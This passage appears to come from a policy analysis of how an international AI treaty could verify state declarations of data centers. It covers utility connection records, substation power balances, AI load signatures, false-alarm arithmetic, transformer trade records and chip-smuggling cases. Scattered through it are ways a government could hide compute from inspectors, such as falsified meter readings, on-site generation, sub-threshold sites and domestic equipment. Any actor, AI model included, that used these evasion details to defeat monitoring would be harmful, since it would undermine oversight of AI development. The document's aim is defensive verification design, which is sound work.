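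An AI treaty with a confidential list of connections would probably attract similar complaints in Europe. It would have a somewhat better defense, because the Aarhus Convention lets governments withhold information when disclosure would harm international relations, national defense or public security. Even so, the treaty's drafters should expect to justify secrecy for each field in the list, since the scholars' main objection to the EU rule is that it covers everything and leaves no room to judge each case. The tiers of access suggested earlier, with public totals and restricted addresses, would be easier to defend than a fully confidential list.

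### Texas makes reporting the price of a connection

Texas has more leverage over developers because it asks them for information before they get a grid connection. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Abbott signed in June 2025, requires applicants for 75 megawatts or more to make the disclosures described earlier and pay at least $100,000 for the first grid study.

The rule on disclosing similar requests covers only requests within Texas that could lead the applicant to change, delay or withdraw the current one. A developer comparing a site in Texas with one in Ohio doesn't have to mention the Ohio site. An international inspectorate that received declarations from many countries could spot some of these duplicates, but only if developers used consistent company names. The rule also hasn't quickly solved the problem of speculative requests, since ERCOT's queue kept growing long after the law passed.

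Companies seem more likely to respond when they could be refused a connection, judging by how many more answered Texas's requests after Abbott threatened this. The Netherlands could not make a comparable threat because its data centers were already running when it asked for their figures. This is another reason for a treaty to require declarations when the developer signs its connection agreement. For existing sites, a government would need fines or the power to disconnect them.

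### The federal plan

In October 2025 US Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, to consider rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. He asked for final action by 30 April 2026. The proposal called for standard study deposits, proof that a project is ready and penalties for withdrawing. It was meant to connect data centers faster and more consistently, and any national data on large loads would be a by-product.

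The proposal's threshold is close to those suggested here for an AI treaty, but its coverage would be patchy. It applies to loads that connect directly to the transmission network, so a 25-megawatt data center on a local distribution line could fall outside it. Most of Texas would also be excluded, because ERCOT's grid is largely separate from its neighbors and mostly beyond FERC's authority. States have traditionally controlled how customers connect, so the proposal raised a dispute over jurisdiction before any reporting had begun. If the United States joined a treaty, Congress would probably have to settle this question in the law implementing it.

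The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, offers another possible route. Its standards bind only organizations on its register, which have traditionally been utilities, grid operators and power plants, so it had to address its September 2025 alert about large loads to the companies that serve data centers. NERC has considered registering large loads themselves. That would create a list of owners with continuing legal duties, which is closer to what a treaty needs than a queue of applications. But NERC is concerned with whether a sudden change in a site's demand could disturb the grid, and it does not need to know what the computers are doing.

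### A survey that lasted a month

In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, announced a compulsory survey of how much electricity cryptocurrency miners used, who supplied it and what machines they ran. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed survey and invite comments, which takes months. The EIA obtained emergency approval to skip this, arguing that a rising bitcoin price was encouraging more mining and that the extra demand could strain the grid in cold weather.

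The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on 22 February. They argued that there was no emergency and that the survey would force them to hand over sensitive business information under threat of heavy fines. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey the next day, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed. About a week later the EIA agreed to abandon it, destroy any answers it had received, and start again with a proposal that the public could comment on for 60 days.

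The EIA lost because it had acted on an emergency basis. The court did not rule that the government lacked the power to ask miners about their electricity use. Declarations under an AI treaty could be blocked in the same way if an American agency began collecting them on an emergency basis, perhaps after an alarming incident, before Congress had passed a law to support them. The 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for the chip register is barely enough for the EIA's 60-day comment period and the work before and after it. The United States would therefore need its forms and legal authority ready before the treaty took effect.

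A similar settlement would do more damage under a treaty. If a national authority ended a lawsuit by agreeing to destroy its files, the inspectorate might have to return declarations it had already compared with other records, or keep using information that the state was no longer allowed to hold. The treaty could allow the inspectorate to keep submitted declarations whatever happens in domestic courts. American courts might not accept such a clause, but it would at least make the conflict clear in advance.

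The EIA had compiled its count of 137 cryptocurrency mines from sources other than the survey. A government can therefore learn a lot about large loads without their owners' help, though not how much electricity each one actually uses.

### Defense sites and deliberate concealment

The EU directive exempts data centers used for defense and civil protection, along with those that provide services exclusively for these purposes. A commercial data center with one military customer among many still has to report. Exempt sites file nothing, so the EU database doesn't record how many there are or how much power they draw. This may be tolerable among allies, but under an AI treaty between rivals, nobody could tell an exempt data center from one the state had hidden, which is another reason not to exempt military sites entirely.

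None of these schemes dealt with a government that wanted to hide a data center. The EU's member states had agreed to the directive, and Texas wanted to know which projects were real. Information was missing mostly because companies withheld it or officials weren't ready to collect it. Governments could probably solve many of these administrative problems with better forms, earlier deadlines and access to utility files.

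A government that wanted to hide a site could leave it out of the reports while requiring every company to report on time and checking that the figures were consistent. By the measures the European Commission used, that country would rank above every member of the EU.

Poor reporting by honest states would also make concealment easier. If half of a country's data centers are missing from the list for ordinary reasons, the government can blame one more omission on a late form or an uncooperative landlord. A missing site needs an explanation when nearly every other known site is listed. The treaty's first task would therefore be to get routine declarations close to complete, even from countries that nobody suspects.

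## Checking declarations against utility records

A utility keeps detailed records of its large customers because it has to build equipment for them, keep their supply stable and bill them. An inspectorate could check a state's declarations against those records. Nobody seems to have tested this by leaving an AI data center off a real list and seeing whether the omission could be detected from the utility's records, so any estimate of how well it would work is based on how grids normally operate.

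### What the files contain

| Record | Who has it | How hard it is to falsify | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection agreement | The utility, the customer and often a lender | Easy to withhold, harder to rewrite once others have copies | The full register, and originals for a sample |
| Transformer ratings | The utility's engineers and the manufacturer | Hard, because the machine is there to look at | Nameplates and factory test certificates |
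| Metered demand, usually every 15 or 30 minutes | The utility, and in some countries a separate metering company | Easy for one customer, unless the substation's total also has to agree | A year of readings for each large customer |
| Bills and payments | The utility, the customer, auditors and tax officials | Fairly hard, because the payments also appear in bank records | Yearly totals, and bank records for a sample |
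| Network plans | Planners, regulators and contractors | Hard for old editions, which many people have | Diagrams and demand forecasts from the past ten years |
| Operating data, usually every few seconds | The control room, and neighboring operators for shared lines | Hardest, because thousands of readings have to agree | Flows at each substation and a log of switching |

Operating data is hard to fake because the power that enters a substation has to equal the power that leaves it, apart from small losses. Control rooms run software that compares neighboring meter readings and flags any that are inconsistent. If an official deleted a data center's customer file, the substation's meters would still show the power leaving. To hide the data center, the official would also have to lower the readings on every line back to the power plants, or invent other customers to account for the difference.

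An engineer with a full model of the network could calculate a consistent set of false readings. But the control room needs the true readings to run the grid safely, so the utility would have to maintain both sets for years and rely on everyone who saw both to keep quiet.

Transformer ratings are hard to fake but less informative, because they show only how large a hidden load could be. Substations usually have a spare transformer in case one fails, so a site with two 200-megawatt transformers may never deliver more than 200 megawatts.

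### Three checks

The inspectorate would start by comparing the state's declaration with the utility's register of connections. If the register lists 412 connections above 10 megawatts and the declaration lists 400, inspectors ask about the other 12. Closed factories, mergers and late forms will probably explain most of them. This check takes little work, and it would have found many of the data centers missing from the EU database. It works less well against a government that hides a site on purpose, which would presumably remove the site from the register too.

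The second check adds up the loads below each substation:

unexplained power = metered flow into the substation − metered demand of declared sites − estimated demand of everyone else − losses

The third applies the same idea to the whole country over a year:

unexplained energy = energy supplied − energy billed − estimated losses

Energy supplied is the output of the country's power plants plus imports, minus exports. These two checks can reveal a site missing from every list because they start from the electricity, not from a list of sites.

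### Why the national total is too coarse

Suppose a country uses 300 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, about as much as the United Kingdom, and hides a 100-megawatt data center that runs at 90% of its capacity. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the data center uses about 788,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.79 TWh, which is 0.26% of the country's electricity use.

If the country normally loses 7% of its electricity between power plants and customers, its losses come to 21 TWh. The utility infers most of that figure from the gap between supply and bills, which also includes theft, faulty meters and street lights without meters. If the estimate is off by half a percentage point, the error is 1.5 TWh, nearly twice what the hidden data center uses. The country uses 0.82 TWh on an average day, so a billing year that starts one day late could also hide the data center completely.

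A site of this size would matter to the treaty, because it could break a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year.

Suppose the same data center gets its power from a substation that can deliver 200 megawatts. The substation also supplies a declared factory that draws 30 megawatts and a town that averages 40, and its equipment loses about 1 megawatt. Its meters show an average flow of 161 megawatts. The factory, the town and the losses account for 71 megawatts, which leaves 90.

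Ordinary error can't account for a gap that large. Good meters for large customers are accurate to about half a percent, so the two main readings would be off by less than 1 megawatt each. A 10% error in the estimate for the town would add another 4 megawatts. The total error would then be around 5 megawatts, and the gap is 18 times that. Inspectors could make the result clearer by using readings from three in the morning, when the town uses less power and rooftop solar panels produce nothing, but the data center is still running.

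How much a hidden site stands out depends on how much other electricity flows past the same meter:

| Where the check takes place | Average flow | Share due to a 100 MW site | Share due to a 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 34,200 MW | 0.26% | 0.03% |
| Region | 3,000 MW | 3% | 0.3% |
| Large transmission substation | 500 MW | 18% | 1.8% |
| The 200 MW substation | 161 MW | 56% | 5.6% |
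| Local substation | 40 MW | Too big to connect | 23% |

With an error of about 3%, as in the substation example, inspectors could find a 100-megawatt site from readings at the substations where electricity leaves the high-voltage transmission network. A country that uses 300 TWh a year might have 350 of these substations. The inspectorate could check them all continuously, since a year of quarter-hourly readings from them is about 12 million numbers, which an ordinary computer can handle. To find a 10-megawatt site, inspectors would often need readings from the local substations one level down. The country might have several thousand of those, which the inspectorate could check by sampling.

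Very large data centers often have a substation to themselves. In that case, verifiers only need to check whether each line out of the transmission network ends at a declared site or a known local network, without adding up any figures.

A data center inside or next to a power plant can take electricity before it reaches any of these substations. Wasil and colleagues list this among the ways to evade energy monitoring. Inspectors could compare what the plant's generators produce with what it sends to the grid. A plant usually uses a few percent of its electricity for its own pumps and fans, so a much larger gap would need explaining.

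### Telling a data center from a smelter

If a state declared a data center as a factory, the site would pass all three checks because its megawatts would match the utility records. To detect the false declaration, inspectors would have to look at how the site's demand changes over time.

Flat daily demand distinguishes an AI data center from offices, shops and single-shift factories, but not from a smelter. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering problems, describes AI training as similar to a large, steady industrial load when measured hour by hour.

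According to the same review, when many of a facility's chips fall idle together, its power can drop from nearly full to between 20% and 25% within seconds, and recover just as fast. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes swings of tens of megawatts that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds, sometimes with much faster ripples on top. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) contrasts such swings with the smooth demand of steady industrial plants.

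A billing meter that records one average every 15 minutes would not show power swings that last only seconds. A control room that takes a reading every four seconds could follow a 20-second swing but not a one-second swing. To capture the faster swings, inspectors would need an instrument that records many times a second, which utilities have at some substations but not all.

These are the patterns that inspectors might expect, though individual sites vary:

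| Site | Over a day | Over seconds | When power is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Nearly flat, with drops between jobs | Large, regular swings | Usually keeps running |
| AI inference (running finished models for users) | Higher when users are awake | Fairly smooth | Usually keeps running |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Flat | Steady | Often switches off |
| Aluminum smelter | Flat for months | Mostly steady | Can cut back briefly |
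| Steelworks with electric furnaces | Rises and falls with each batch | Large, irregular swings | May delay a batch |
| Cold store | Higher in hot weather | Steps as compressors start and stop | Can pause for a few hours |

Cryptocurrency mines may be the easiest to distinguish from AI training, at least where electricity prices vary. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026) calls them the most flexible kind of data center because their computing tasks are so simple, whereas AI training needs uninterrupted power. If a declared mine keeps running through every price spike, inspectors should ask why. Cold stores matter mainly if the threshold is near 1 megawatt, since few reach 10 megawatts.

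A site's behavior during a grid fault could also help show whether it is a data center. Grid operators have seen more than a gigawatt of data center demand disappear within seconds of a transmission line fault. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) explains that automatic switches may disconnect data centers from the grid to protect their equipment. If a site declared as a smelter disconnected after a minor disturbance, it would deserve a visit, although smelters sometimes disconnect too.

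The evidence for these patterns is weaker than the number of papers suggests. *Forced Oscillations* notes that researchers have typically used simple square waves because they lacked real data. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) relies partly on educated estimates, the example profiles in *Nuclear fusion for AI* are synthetic, and those in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) are illustrative. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* uses measurements but notes that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose how much power their facilities use. There seems to be no published test of whether someone could pick out AI data centers from a mixed list of industrial sites using only meter readings.

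The swings may also become less useful as a sign of AI training. They can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so data center owners have good reason to smooth them with batteries or software. A smooth load therefore doesn't rule out AI training.

Inference is even harder to recognize. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes inference data centers as having a smooth daily pattern of demand, like traditional data centers. It puts traditional data centers at up to 100 megawatts and AI training sites at hundreds of megawatts or more, but a developer who wanted to avoid attention could build a smaller site.

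### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose a country declares 400 large loads as something other than data centers, but two of them are AI data centers. Inspectors apply a test, based on patterns of use, that detects 90% of data centers and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. On average, it flags about 40 ordinary sites and 1.8 data centers, so only about one in 23 flagged sites is a data center.

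The 10% is a guess, and it is probably too low for a country with many smelters, chip factories and paper mills. If the test wrongly flagged 30% of ordinary sites, there would be about 120 false alarms, and one flag in 67 would be correct.

These odds would be far too poor to justify accusing a government, but they might be acceptable for choosing where to send inspectors. Each visit would be short, and the inspectorate could work through 42 flagged sites in a year or two. If the treaty allowed only 20 inspections a year, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit on routine inspections at certain plants, it would take just over two years.

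A second test would shorten the list. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that power records and satellite images provide independent evidence, so either can flag a building that the other doesn't. If inspectors visited only sites that also failed an equally good test based on images of their cooling equipment, false alarms would fall from 40 to 4, but the chance of missing a hidden data center would rise from 10% to 19%. In practice the two tests wouldn't be fully independent, because a chip factory has both a steady load and a lot of cooling.

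The substation check produces a different kind of false alarm. Utilities move customers from one substation to another during repairs, meters fail, and estimates for small customers drift. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 3% of the flow, and inspectors compare 350 substations every month. If they investigate whenever the unexplained power exceeds two standard deviations, random error alone would cause about 96 false alarms a year. At three standard deviations, it would cause about six.

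Inspectors looking for a 100-megawatt site can use the stricter rule, because in the earlier example the gap was 90 megawatts and three standard deviations would be about 14. A hidden 10-megawatt site that drew 9 megawatts would fall below that threshold. Averaging over a year would help if the errors were random from month to month, but it would not remove a persistent error in the estimate of the town's demand.

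### What the verification papers expect

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight detailed sets of verification proposals and finds that five include power monitoring as a way to find hidden computing capacity. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, comes closest to the checks described here. They write that if states had to declare their data centers, information about the electricity network could help reveal any they had left out. Even coarse information might be enough for this, though it would show very little about what the computers were doing.

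Checking declarations against utility records could reveal more about a state's grid than it wants to share. One possible solution is for the inspected state and the state checking it to feed their grid data into a secure computer that runs only agreed queries. The inspected state would supply its declared network and the checking state its own intelligence estimates, and neither would see the other's data.

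Harack and colleagues admit that the answers could still reveal too much. Suppose the computer reports whether a district contains an undeclared load above 50 megawatts. Someone who chooses the districts could halve the search area with each question, and ten questions would narrow a country of 500,000 square kilometers to about 500. The state under inspection might also learn from the questions what its rival already knew. Fixing the districts and the number of questions in the treaty would reduce both risks.

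In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart are more skeptical about finding data centers by their power use. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider that too little to reveal a secret site. Twenty such sites could do the work of 100,000 chips. Even if splitting the work made it 30% more expensive, they expect a determined government could afford it. They conclude that a treaty should mainly track chips.

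Their argument is strong against a duty to declare connections that starts at 10 megawatts, since none of the twenty sites would have to be declared. The substation check could in principle find a 6-megawatt load, which would be 15% of the flow through a 40-megawatt local substation. But inspectors would have to examine thousands of these substations, and a new bakery or housing estate could cause a similar increase.

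Scher and Thiergart also describe "power accounting" for data centers that inspectors already know about, in which inspectors compare a site's actual power draw with the draw expected from its registered chips. If a site has registered 10,000 H100s, its servers should need about 13 megawatts. If they draw 20 megawatts, the extra 7 could be powering about 5,400 unregistered H100s. The calculation gets harder when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones.

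Power per rack could help inspectors check sites that hold both traditional and AI equipment. According to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, a rack of traditional equipment uses 7 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack in an AI data center can use 30 to 100. A hall with 500 traditional racks should therefore draw no more than about 5 megawatts, excluding cooling. If it drew 20 megawatts, an inspector would have good reason to open some racks and check for AI equipment.

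*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also puts its power meters inside declared data centers. The meters are part of one of its six main layers of verification, in which inspectors check that the computing work a company reports accounts for all the work its chips could have done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat inspections of suspected secret sites as only a supplement, because other methods would first have to find the sites and might miss well-hidden ones. They also judge overall power draw too coarse a measure to show whether a particular kind of AI development or deployment breaks the rules.

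Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about estimating operations from energy use. The 0.79 TWh in the earlier example would allow about 1.8 × 10^27 operations with H100s and about 3 × 10^27 with B200s. Inspectors could conclude that the site could have exceeded a limit of 10^27 operations, but they couldn't calculate how many it had performed.

### When the utility can't be trusted

All these checks depend on the utility's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect power monitoring to work only partly against a deliberately hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and not at all against one with 10,000. A treaty could require utilities to hand over their records, but it couldn't guarantee that the records hadn't been falsified, particularly if the utility took orders from the government under inspection.

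Inspectors could visit a random sample of substations at short notice. They would count the outgoing lines, read the nameplates on the transformers and compare the live readings with what the utility had reported for the same hour. They could use satellite images beforehand to check whether the layout matched the utility's diagram. Governments should find the visits fairly easy to accept. Harack and colleagues think an inspector who only walks through a data center is very unlikely to learn important secrets. A substation reveals even less about AI work, though it reveals more about the grid.

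Random visits alone would be a slow way to find one hidden site. If inspectors visited 35 of 350 substations each year, they would have a 10% chance of reaching the one supplying the site in the first year and a 41% chance over five years. They could use transformer ratings to narrow the list to substations with enough capacity to supply another 100 megawatts, perhaps only 80 of the 350. Choosing the 35 visits from those 80 would raise their chance to 44% in the first year and 68% over two years.

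The inspectorate could also install its own meters without touching the high-voltage lines. Substations already contain instrument transformers, which reduce the current and voltage to levels a meter can handle, and an inspector could clip a sensor around the low-voltage wires that come out of them. Inspectors would have to test the instrument transformers first, because a false scaling ratio could make a flow of 161 megawatts look like 71. Seals and a camera would then show whether anyone had interfered with the equipment.

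If the meters were accurate, comparing two numbers would be enough to catch a state that had edited 90 megawatts out of its records.

Installing permanent meters at all 350 substations would be a large project, but not an unprecedented one. The IAEA reports more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world, figures that Scher and colleagues repeat. Using 40 portable sets that inspectors moved every month would be cheaper and would allow 480 placements a year, enough to cover each substation at least once. A state that knew the schedule could switch off a hidden data center while the meter was there, so the inspectorate would have to keep the schedule secret and leave some meters in place permanently.

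For the substation check, each meter could send only a daily total and keep its detailed readings under seal at the substation until a mismatch gave inspectors a reason to open them. This would avoid giving a foreign organization live readings from a country's whole grid, which would alarm any government. The detailed readings would have to include several samples a second if inspectors wanted to look for the swings in power use caused by AI training.

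None of these meters would register a data center that generated all its own electricity and had no link to the grid. To find one, inspectors would need other evidence, such as fuel deliveries, satellite images or records of imported turbines and chips.

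## Checking declarations against trade records

A large data center needs heavy electrical equipment whether it takes power from the grid or generates its own, and in most countries at least some of that equipment comes from abroad. The exporting country has a record of the sale that the importing government can't edit. Inspectors could compare these records with the connections a state has declared and ask about any equipment that doesn't match any of them.

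Nobody seems to have tried this with a hidden data center. The closest precedent is the search for smuggled AI chips, in which researchers have compared customs records from several countries.

### What a large site has to buy

Almost every country classifies traded goods with the same six-digit codes, called the Harmonized System, and many add digits for finer categories. Some codes cover only equipment above a certain size, which makes them more useful for finding large sites. Size limits for transformers and generators are in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), and 1,000 kVA is roughly one megawatt. The codes and limits in this table are international, but the numbers of manufacturers are rough estimates.

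| Equipment | Code | Category starts at | Manufacturers | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large liquid-filled transformers | 8504.23 | Above 10,000 kVA | Probably about a hundred | Substations, power plants, heavy industry |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 8535.29 | 72.5 kilovolts | Dozens | The same |
| Gas turbines | 8411.82 | Above 5 MW | Three make most of the largest | Power plants, pipelines, oil platforms |
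| Generators for turbines | 8501.64 | Above 750 kVA | Dozens | Power plants, ships |
| Gas-engine generating sets | 8502.20 | No limit | Dozens | Farms, factories, hospitals |
| Diesel generating sets | 8502.13 | Above 375 kVA | Hundreds | Backup for any large building |
| Chillers | Mostly 8418.69 | No limit | Hundreds | Offices, hospitals, food plants |
| Processors, including AI chips | 8542.31 | No limit | A handful for leading AI chips | Phones, cars, appliances |
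| Servers | Several under 8471 | No limit | Dozens | All other computing |

Large transformers are the best equipment to look for in trade records. Their category starts at about 10 megawatts, the declaration threshold suggested earlier, but has no upper limit, so it includes transformers for the biggest power plants. The United States divides the category further, at 60,000 and 100,000 kVA. The US International Trade Commission's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States* (2026) also specifies how importers must report each transformer's weight, including its oil and cooling equipment. Weight is a fair guide to capacity, and probably a better one than price.

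The categories for generators are less helpful because the top American size class starts at 75 kVA. The 620 gas engines permitted at Stargate Frontier in Texas average about 4.2 megawatts each. If a developer imported such engines as complete generating sets, they would fall in that class, but so could a farm's generator with a fiftieth of the power.

The codes for chips and servers barely separate AI hardware from other hardware. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site Observatory of Economic Complexity (OEC), uses the processor code as a stand-in for AI chips and counts $304 billion of imports worldwide in 2023, including the processors in ordinary consumer goods. For servers, it uses one of the codes under 8471, with $35 billion of imports.

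### Two records of one shipment

Most international shipments appear in two countries' statistics, once as an export and once as an import. Economists call the two sets of figures mirror statistics, and compare them to find errors, tax evasion and smuggling. The figures rarely match exactly, for several ordinary reasons:

- **Freight.** Importers usually include shipping and insurance in the value of goods, while exporters leave them out. Datamyne, a company that sells trade data, values large transformers in this way. Shipping costs matter more for a transformer that weighs over 100 tons than for a box of chips.
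- **Re-export.** The importing country usually records where goods were made, while the exporting country records the last destination it knows of. If a Korean transformer passes through Singapore on its way to Indonesia, the countries may disagree about who traded with whom.
- **Timing.** A transformer that leaves port in December may arrive in January and count toward a different year.
- **Misclassification.** Two customs offices may put the same machine under different codes, or the shipper may lie. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million that someone had declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

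The best-documented gap in server trade also involves Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Freight costs can't explain a sixfold difference. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with about $3 billion of chips smuggled to China. At Scher and colleagues' price for H100s, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, enough for a data center of roughly 160 megawatts.

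Some of the gap could have an innocent cause. If a company sent Malaysian-made servers to China through Singapore, China might record them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded exports to Singapore. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that Wiwynn assembles server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor and that Super Micro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.

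A surge in imports is just as ambiguous. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But Malaysia was building many data centers of its own at the time, and the figure covers all kinds of computers.

The gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures was visible because anyone evading American export controls had a reason to hide the goods from customs officers in Malaysia, but much less reason to hide them on arrival in China. Under an AI treaty, the importing state would have the reason to hide them. Inspectors should therefore look for exports with no matching import, and treat the exporter's figures as more reliable. They would also need each country's original figures. OEC's AI trade data come from BACI, a database that reconciles the two sides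 and so removes the discrepancies inspectors would be looking for.

### Two transformers in a year's imports

Suppose a state hides a 100-megawatt data center that draws on the public grid. The site might need two main transformers of 120,000 kVA each, so that either could carry the full load if the other failed. At an assumed 2019 price of $2 million each, they would cost $4 million. *China*, a market-data page on transformer imports, gives 2019 totals for four countries:

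| Country | Imports of transformers above 10,000 kVA, 2019 | Share that two transformers would represent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $890.7 million | 0.4% |
| Indonesia | $112.7 million | 3.5% |
| China | $103.4 million | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | $100.6 million | 4.0% |

None of these shares would stand out. Datamyne put American imports in July 2020 at $101.6 million, 86% more than a year earlier. That increase, about $47 million, was nearly twelve times the price of the two transformers. Prices also vary, and a 4% rise would increase a country's total as much as the hidden site would.

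The data center would also need several dozen smaller transformers to lower the voltage for its computer halls. These would be even harder to notice, because the US Census Bureau puts liquid-filled transformers between 650 and 10,000 kVA in a single main category, and utilities routinely buy them for shopping centers and housing estates.

Totals could be more useful for a small country. If it normally imported $5 million of large transformers a year, another $4 million would be an 80% increase, and inspectors could reasonably ask what the extra transformers were for. But they still wouldn't know where the transformers had been installed, and the explanation might be a new power plant.

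### What suppliers know

Manufacturers can trace individual machines. In November 2026, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips, found in a Shanghai data center, to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte had shipped it legally as a sample unit in late 2025, with export permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). A single rack would not have shown up in trade totals. But Gigabyte's records identified only the first buyer, and someone had to find the rack before the company could trace it.

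Malaysia's trade minister responded by urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, but it requires no license to import them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The government therefore had to ask a foreign supplier who in Malaysia had bought the chips. An honest government might also have to ask foreign suppliers to learn about some of its own large data centers.

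Customs records for single shipments are more detailed than national totals but less detailed than supplier files. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for diverted AI chips in six months of government records and trade data. It counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so it believes the true volume was higher. A smuggler who describes servers as electric components would avoid this kind of search. Some importers in Britain are easy to identify because *Liquid dielectric transformers*, a page from the tax authority HMRC, lets anyone search for businesses that have traded large transformers with countries outside the EU.

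Delivery addresses should be more reliable for large transformers than for chips. A factory usually builds a large transformer to order, for the voltages at a particular substation. Moving one takes heavy-lift cranes and special trailers or rail cars, and the manufacturer's engineers often help install it. This makes it harder for a buyer to secretly forward a transformer to another country than to forward a server rack.

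The Additional Protocol already makes states report exports of listed nuclear equipment with the intended place of use. An AI treaty could have a similar supplier report, extended to domestic sales:

1. Manufacturers would report every delivery of a transformer above 10,000 kVA or a gas turbine above 5 megawatts, and every group of generators for one customer that totals 10 megawatts or more.
2. Each report would give the serial numbers, capacity, delivery date, buyer and address of installation.
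3. Governments would send the reports to the inspectorate every quarter, and the receiving state would have 60 days to confirm a delivery if asked.
4. Owners would report any later move, resale or scrapping.

Circuit breakers and chillers are probably too common to include, but the number of large transformers seems manageable. World trade in them came to $6.56 billion in 2023, according to OEC's *850423 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)*. At $1 million to $3 million each, that would be about 2,200 to 6,600 transformers, plus those that never crossed a border. Datamyne listed 116 suppliers that had shipped such transformers to the United States over a 12-month period ending in 2020, though some may have been traders rather than manufacturers.

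Suppose the reports show 60 large transformers going to one country in a year. Inspectors match 57 of them to declared sites, power plants and known substations, and ask about the other three. Those three would be a far better lead than a 4% rise in imports. The check would fail if a utility ordered the transformers for an ordinary substation and then ran a line from there to the hidden site, but the substation balance described in the previous section could reveal that. The check would also miss a transformer that a utility had bought before the treaty and later moved to the hidden site.

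Manufacturers would object to handing over their order books, and governments would worry about what the reports revealed. A delivery address can identify a new arms factory as easily as a data center. The inspectorate would have to protect these reports as carefully as the declarations.

### What electricity adds to chip tracing

AI chips are better suited to tracking than transformers because they have a more specific use and fewer companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that leading AI chips need, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their high-bandwidth memory, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record almost every new AI chip.

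Tracing chips that already exist is harder. The Epoch AI data mentioned earlier link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Of the rest, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, 1.12 million are in a general category for China and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some known and some not. These figures probably measure computing capacity rather than individual chips, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

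Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns chips from company disclosures, analysts and press reports, without tracking individual chips. A company may keep its chips in another country or rent them to someone else, so knowing the owner doesn't establish where the chips are or who uses them. The data leave out smuggled chips, and most of the figures count chips as delivered when the manufacturer's immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, receives them.

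Customs records can help show which country chips ended up in. Epoch AI has used them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. A list of electrical connections would add the address of each site. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents with other owners would need around 3,200 megawatts if they were all B200s and 5,200 if they were all H100s, including cooling. If the owners kept them in large data centers, those sites would appear on a complete list of connections above 10 megawatts, even if nobody had traced the chips.

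The same reasoning applies to smuggled chips, which can enter a country on false papers but still need a building with enough power to run them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The median quantity would need roughly 630 to 1,030 megawatts.

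If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, the connection list would matter most in the first year or two. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would then need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach hidden sites afterwards. That depends on near-perfect tracking, so in practice the list would remain useful as a check on lost shipments and on tracked chips that someone had moved.

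Without chip tracking, a treaty would have to rely much more on declarations and supplier reports. These could show that a state had built a large site, but inspectors would have to visit to learn whether it contained AI chips, and new chips could keep flowing to sites below the threshold. The treaty could still make it harder to build one huge data center in secret, but it could do very little to prevent a state from building twenty small ones.

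### Countries that make their own equipment

The most serious objection is that a country with its own factories leaves few foreign records to check. China was the largest exporter of large transformers in 2023, with $1.55 billion, or 24% of world trade. South Korea came next with $523 million. China imported only $103.4 million worth in 2019, although it has the world's largest electricity system. If Beijing wanted to equip a hidden site, it could buy both transformers from a Chinese factory without creating a customs record abroad. China's export figures are also a poor guide to how much it makes, because they exclude domestic sales.

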